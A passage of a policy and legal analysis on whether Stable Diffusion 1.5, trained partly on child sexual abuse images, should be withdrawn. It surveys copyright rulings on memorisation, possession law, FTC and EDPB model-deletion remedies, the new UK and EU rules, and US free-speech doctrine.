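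Withdrawing the models could stop some less determined or less skilled people from misusing them. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes the arrival of open-source diffusion models as a major change because it allowed wider misuse, including by people without technical expertise. If easy access increased misuse, making access harder should reduce it somewhat. Schoolchildren who make sexual images of classmates are an important group, but many of them use websites and apps that generate the images for them. The operators of those services have their own copies of the models, so ending downloads would not immediately affect the services.

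### Would offenders use other models?

People can download newer models that make better pictures than version 1.5. If those models are equally useful to offenders, removing version 1.5 alone would change little.

Thorn found that in 2024 offenders still preferred derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on explicit images, although SDXL had been available for about a year. The large collection of explicit derivatives and add-ons probably explains much of this preference. Thiel also told Hendrix that generating explicit images with Stable Diffusion takes little computing power and that people can train it at home. Version 1.5's advantage has probably shrunk since then, so withdrawing it would probably help less now than it would have in 2023.

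The possibility that offenders will switch to newer models is a reason to apply the same capability test to those models, as Thorn's second ground already requires, not to keep offering version 1.5. Even if every offender switched to a model trained on cleaned data, platforms would at least have stopped distributing weights that might contain a victim's photograph.

Thorn concedes, however, that even if the model's original developers had followed every recommended practice, the effect would have been limited unless the hobbyists who trained it further did the same. It has heard that companies lack tools and financial incentives, and it believes that many hobbyists doubt either that there is harm or that the precautions are worthwhile. Thorn concludes that voluntary promises will not persuade everyone and that legislation is needed.

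### Researchers who need the model

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is unusually valuable for research because outsiders know much more about its training data than they do about the data behind most image generators. Verma and colleagues needed this knowledge to estimate how many photographs it takes for a model to learn a face. Thiel himself told Hendrix that researchers still had to study, as safely as possible, how the abuse material had affected version 1.5.

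Platforms could accommodate this by giving the weights only to people who state their purpose and affiliation, much as LAION does with Re-LAION-5B. Some applicants would lie, and somebody might leak a copy, but thousands of copies already exist, so another leak would add little risk. The restriction would do more harm to independent researchers with no university or company affiliation, so platforms should give them a way to apply too.

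Researchers and platforms may also welcome clearer conditions, since *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) argues that providing a model can expose them to legal risk. Restricted access would not help companies whose products still depend on version 1.5. They would need time to switch, but the model is old enough that a deadline of some months seems reasonable.

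### Does withdrawal punish openness?

Thiel could investigate Stable Diffusion's training data only because LAION had published the list of links. He told Hendrix that he expected people to blame open-source models for the problem, but suspected that closed models also had the problem to varying degrees. Fortune (2023) points out that his team scanned only LAION's dataset, so other public collections may also contain abuse images.

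A rule that removes models known to have used abuse images could favour developers who keep their data secret, and it would discourage developers from checking old data. Suppose a company finds one abuse image among two billion pictures a year after training. If it has to withdraw its model after reporting the image, while a rival that never checked can keep its model available, companies have a strong reason not to look. Later versions of Stable Diffusion already came with vaguer descriptions of their data, and *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* suggests that scrutiny of LAION may be part of the reason.

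Thorn's first ground has a serious problem as a general rule, because lists of known abuse images keep growing and almost any model trained on billions of web pictures may eventually turn out to have learned from one. It would make more sense to give a developer who reports such a discovery time to assess the risk and make the correction in the next retraining. Immediate withdrawal would still be right if the model could reproduce a victim's photograph or if people were widely using it for abuse.

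Withdrawing models because of what they can do creates less of this problem, since it applies equally whether their training data is open or secret. It still affects downloadable models more than those that companies run on their own servers, where they can screen requests and pictures. That difference is fair, since users of a downloaded model can remove its protections.

Platforms could also stop giving an advantage to developers who say little about their training data. Portnoff suggests that Civitai ask everyone who uploads a model how they screened their training data, and refuse to host it if the answer is too vague. Civitai worried that publishing the answers would direct offenders to the least protected models. Portnoff's solution is for the platform to use the answers to decide whether to accept a model before anyone can download it.

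## What does the law say about a model trained on illegal images?

No court appears to have ruled on whether a model is illegal because its developers trained it on abuse images. In copyright cases, courts in England and Germany have disagreed on whether a model can contain its training data. Regulators in the United States and Europe can order companies to delete models built on wrongly obtained data, though none appears to have done so because of abuse images. The new British and European rules on image generators depend mainly on a model's purpose and what it can produce, so they could cover a model trained without abuse images and miss one trained on them.

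### Do the weights contain the images?

If the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 contain abuse images, anyone who has downloaded the model may possess those images. The closest court rulings on whether weights can contain images are in copyright cases.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in England for training Stable Diffusion on its pictures. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains why Getty dropped two claims at the end of the trial. Getty could not show that Stability had copied the pictures in the UK during training, partly because Stability had kept limited records. It also dropped its claim about copies in the model's output after Stability agreed to block the relevant prompts. Blocking prompts suppresses those outputs without removing anything from the model's weights.

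Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy", because making it had required copying Getty's pictures. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025. She accepted that the law on infringing copies can apply to something intangible, such as a computer file (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But an infringing copy has to be a copy, and she held that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). In the single-weight example, the 5 is not a copy of the 2, the 4 or the 9, even though calculating it required all three.

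The judgment is a weak guide to how the law treats memorised pictures. Getty argued that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025), so its case did not depend on showing that the model had memorised anything. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had recovered about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the judge's description of the weights fits those images poorly.

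A High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case in November 2026. On 23 November, Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as current, so the High Court's ruling appears to stand for now.

A Munich court reached a different result one week after the English judgment. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce almost word for word. According to Mondaq's *AI And Copyright*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's output and concluded that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form. It held that this memorisation was an act of copying. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds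 GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, adds that the exception for text and data mining covered copies made to build a training dataset, but not the training of the model.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*. A filter that only stopped ChatGPT from displaying the lyrics would therefore not satisfy the order. The case was still pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court in September 2026.

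The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because GEMA had evidence that the models could reproduce particular texts, whereas Getty's argument would have applied even to a model that had memorised nothing. A court could agree with both and hold that a model's weights contain only the works the model has memorised.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, defend roughly this position under US law. They say a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of the work from the model. US copyright law defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, with a machine's help if necessary. A compressed photograph is a copy even though its raw data looks nothing like the picture, and Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is also a copy of whatever it has memorised. They reject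 the objection that a model holds only statistical patterns, because a pattern that is detailed enough can be the work itself.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a 15-word caption and a random starting number make Stable Diffusion produce a near-copy of a particular photograph. The caption and number together contain fewer than 1,000 bits, while the photograph might take up 400,000 bits as an ordinary compressed file, so almost all the detail must have come from the model. The model fills in most of the detail in every picture it makes, but the detail matches an existing photograph only when the picture is memorised.

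Some lawyers think the Munich court stretched the idea of copying too far by treating incidental memorisation as infringement. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the ruling undermines the purpose of the European exception for text and data mining. This objection has little force for abuse images, because no such exception allows a company to collect them.

### Why copyright does not settle possession

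Laws on abuse images use different definitions from copyright law, so copyright rulings do not decide whether somebody who has a model possesses abuse images. US federal law counts stored data as a visual depiction if it is "capable of conversion into a visual image". The UK's Protection of Children Act 1978 has nearly the same wording for photographs. A person who keeps an abuse image in a compressed or encrypted file therefore possesses it, even though nobody can see the picture until a program converts the file.

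A memorised abuse image could well meet this definition, since a program can convert the weights and a caption into the picture. But the definition can't reasonably cover everything a model can generate, because then anyone with a capable model would possess an almost unlimited number of illegal images that nobody had ever made.

The UK government does not seem to read the existing law that broadly. Its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says that models that offenders have trained on "vast quantities of abuse imagery" are "not currently illegal". If training on abuse images were enough to put the images in the weights, possessing such a model would already be an offence. However, the factsheet does not discuss memorised photographs, and a government's summary does not bind a court.

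Even a court that took the broad view would probably not convict an ordinary user. US federal law requires a person to possess the material knowingly, and UK law has a defence for people who had not seen an image and had no reason to suspect that it was indecent. Most people with Stable Diffusion 1.5 do not know whether it can reproduce an abuse image. A platform would be in a weaker position if it kept offering a model after a child protection organisation had told it that the model reproduced a known photograph.

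### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to destroy models built on data they should not have had. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and received such an order in 2021. The FTC alleged that the company led users to believe it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on, when for most users it was on automatically. It also alleged that Everalbum kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. The company used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it offered to other businesses.

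Everalbum settled, and the order required it to delete:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
- the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent;
- any models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

Everalbum had 90 days to destroy the models and had to confirm under oath that it had done so. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said the order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

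With this remedy, the FTC did not have to show what any photograph had contributed to a model, because the order covered models that Everalbum had developed even partly with the photos. The order also did not require Everalbum to make its models unlearn the photos. The FTC has since included similar terms in other settlements, such as one in 2022 with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without proper parental consent.

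It would be harder to use the remedy against Stable Diffusion 1.5. Everalbum had deceived its own customers, but the model's developers had made no promises to the children in the abuse images. The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair but not deceptive. It has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that people cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. The victims could not have avoided the training, but it would be harder to prove that the training injured them unless the model could reproduce their photographs.

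Everalbum agreed to the FTC's order, so no court tested whether the agency could have imposed the same terms on an unwilling company. An order also binds only the company it names and those acting with it. The FTC could require one developer to delete its files, but copies would remain on thousands of other people's computers.

### The European opinion on unlawful training data

European data protection authorities can also order the deletion of a model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, explained when this might be justified in its *Opinion 28/2024* of December 2024. The opinion does not discuss abuse images, but it is relevant to them because a photograph of an identifiable child is personal data.

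Much depends on whether the model is anonymous. The Board says a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The developer has to show that the chances of extracting a person's data from the model and of obtaining it through ordinary queries are both insignificant. Authorities have to consider every method that somebody is reasonably likely to use, even if most users would never try it.

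By this test, Stable Diffusion 1.4 is probably not anonymous for everyone in its training data, since more than half of the images that Carlini and colleagues recovered were photographs of a recognisable person. It is unlikely to have memorised the images of most of the abuse victims, so it is probably anonymous for them. Nobody can be sure about a particular victim without a test that few organisations are legally allowed to run.

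The opinion then considers what follows if a developer had no legal right to use the data:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the authority has to decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too.
- If a different company uses such a model, the authority should ask whether that company made a suitable check of how the developer had obtained the data. A company that now adopts Stable Diffusion 1.5 could hardly claim that nobody had warned it.
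- If the model is truly anonymous, the original breach should not affect the lawfulness of using it, because data protection law does not apply to anonymous information.

An authority can respond with a fine, a temporary limit on using the data, or an order to delete the unlawful part of a dataset. If deleting only that part isn't possible, it may order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. Deleting a widely used model because of one ordinary photograph would rarely be proportionate, but the case for deletion would be far stronger if anyone could extract a photograph of a child's abuse from the weights.

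The opinion guides the authorities but does not decide any dispute. It does not address the stricter rules on sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, though those rules would matter here. European data protection law also exempts purely personal or household activity. An authority could therefore order a company to delete its model, but could not use this law against somebody who kept a copy for private use.

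### The UK offence

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator". The term means anything made or adapted "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of", child sexual abuse images, including programs, electronic files and online services. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The offence depends on the model's purpose. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 made it to generate pictures in general, so the model as released most likely falls outside the offence, even though people can misuse it. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet likewise says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models to make abuse images. But the phrase "facilitating the creation of" is broad, and a court might have to decide whether it covers a derived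 model whose maker trained it on explicit pictures of adults knowing that offenders wanted it.

Training data can be evidence of a model's purpose, although it is not part of the definition. A person who deliberately trains a model on a collection of abuse images will struggle to argue that the model had another purpose. The images are much weaker evidence if a developer unknowingly included a few of them among billions.

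The offence could still affect platforms that host derived models. A host is not liable for storing a file if it did not know the file was an abuse image generator, but it must promptly remove the file or block access once it knows. People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. Both rules could discourage a platform from looking closely at its uploads, but ignoring clear warnings would not help it, because the warnings would give it reason to suspect.

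The offence in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* was still not in force in late August 2026. Section 255 brought some parts of the Act into force immediately or after two months, but section 72 needs separate regulations from the Secretary of State.

### The European prohibition

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) goes further than the UK offence because it can cover a system whose developers never wanted it to produce abuse images. It adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, one on sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent and one on child sexual abuse material. They take effect on 2 December 2026, according to IRIS's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

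A company may not place an AI system on the EU market, or put it into service, if its intended purpose is to generate CSAM. The same applies to other systems if both of these conditions hold:

1. The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

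The ability to generate such material therefore does not break the rule by itself. The regulation's introductory text says that companies may develop systems with this ability as long as they have adequate protections. Training data matters only as one possible reason why the output is foreseeable. A landscape generator that could not draw people would not break the rule even if its training data had included an abuse image.

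The regulation also mentions data cleaning as a possible safeguard, alongside refusal training, filters and the detection of abuse. The safeguards must demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Creţu and colleagues found that filtering out most images of children gave only limited protection, so a developer who trained a general image generator on Re-LAION-5B would probably need other safeguards too.

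The two laws would treat some typical models differently:

| Model | UK offence, once in force | EU prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a new public app with no safeguards | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| A derived model adapted to make abuse images | Covered | Covered if somebody offers it as a system in the EU |
| A general generator trained on cleaned data, in an app with strong safeguards | Not covered | Not covered |
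| A landscape generator that cannot draw people, trained on data with one abuse image | Not covered | Not covered |

It is less clear how the EU rule applies to copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that are already online. The prohibition refers to AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models because a system also needs other parts, such as a user interface. A file of weights on a hosting platform may not count as a system. In addition, "placing on the market" means supplying something in the EU for the first time, which happened with version 1.5 in 2022. A company that launches an app built on the model after 2 December would find it much harder to argue that the prohibition doesn't apply.

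Developers cannot avoid the rule by publishing a system for free, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices. Under the Act, however, the corrections expected after misuse should be reasonable given how the developer released the system.

Official guidance could settle some of these questions, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and do not cover the new rules. The prohibition on use applies only to deployers who use a system for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act does not treat a person acting privately as a deployer, so criminal law has to deal with private offenders. According to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*, negotiators have agreed on a directive that would require a criminal offence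 covering AI systems for producing such material. The directive still needed formal adoption in June 2026.

### Are AI-generated images still "virtual" if the model learned from real abuse?

The US Constitution also limits what the law can ban, because it protects some fictional images of abuse as free speech. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban sexual images of real children, mainly because producing the images involves abuse, circulating them continues to harm the child, and selling them encourages more abuse.

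Congress later banned images that only appeared to show a child, including computer-generated ones. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down that part of the law as too broad. It reasoned that a virtual image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production", so *Ferber* did not apply. The Court also rejected the government's argument that such images might encourage offenders or help them groom children, because it considered the link to actual abuse too indirect.

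Stable Diffusion 1.5 seems to weaken that reasoning. If its developers trained it on photographs of real abuse, then making the tool involved real victims, and every abusive image it generates arguably depends partly on their abuse. This argument has some force because the Court described virtual images at a time when a computer-generated picture did not usually depend on thousands of unknown photographs.

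The argument is much less convincing as a reason to treat all of the model's output as unprotected. Nobody has to abuse a child to generate another picture with a trained model. LAION collected the links automatically and paid nobody for the images, so the training gave abusers little reason to produce more. Offenders who seek out abuse images to train their own models may well give them such a reason. A generated picture also does not continue the harm done by a victim's photograph unless it reproduces the photograph or shows someone recognisable as the victim.

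In those two cases, prosecutors don't need the argument about training data. A near-exact copy of an abuse photograph is still a record of the abuse. The Court in *Ashcroft* also left in place a separate ban on altering pictures of identifiable children, noting that such images affect real children and are closer to those in *Ferber*. According to the UK factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to optimised models featuring the likeness of 128 named abuse victims. Pictures that recognisably show those victims are not the kind of virtual images that *Ashcroft* protected.

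If a picture shows no identifiable person, the argument would require proof that the abuse images influenced it. A prosecutor would first have to show which model the defendant used and that its developers trained it on such images. Nobody can currently show that a particular picture would have been meaningfully different without those images, because the model could probably have produced a similar one by combining concepts learned from other images.

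The argument would also remove free speech protection from landscapes generated by the same model, because the abuse images helped shape the weights that produce them. Nobody thinks a landscape loses its protection for that reason. Two identical abusive pictures would also have different legal status if one came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the other from a model trained on clean data. Offenders could then try to avoid prosecution by choosing the cleaner model.

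Obscenity law gives prosecutors a better option, because *Ashcroft* left it in place and it applies even if no real child is depicted. However, the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may possess obscene material privately at home. In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a possession charge against a man accused of generating obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion, but allowed other charges to continue. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal.
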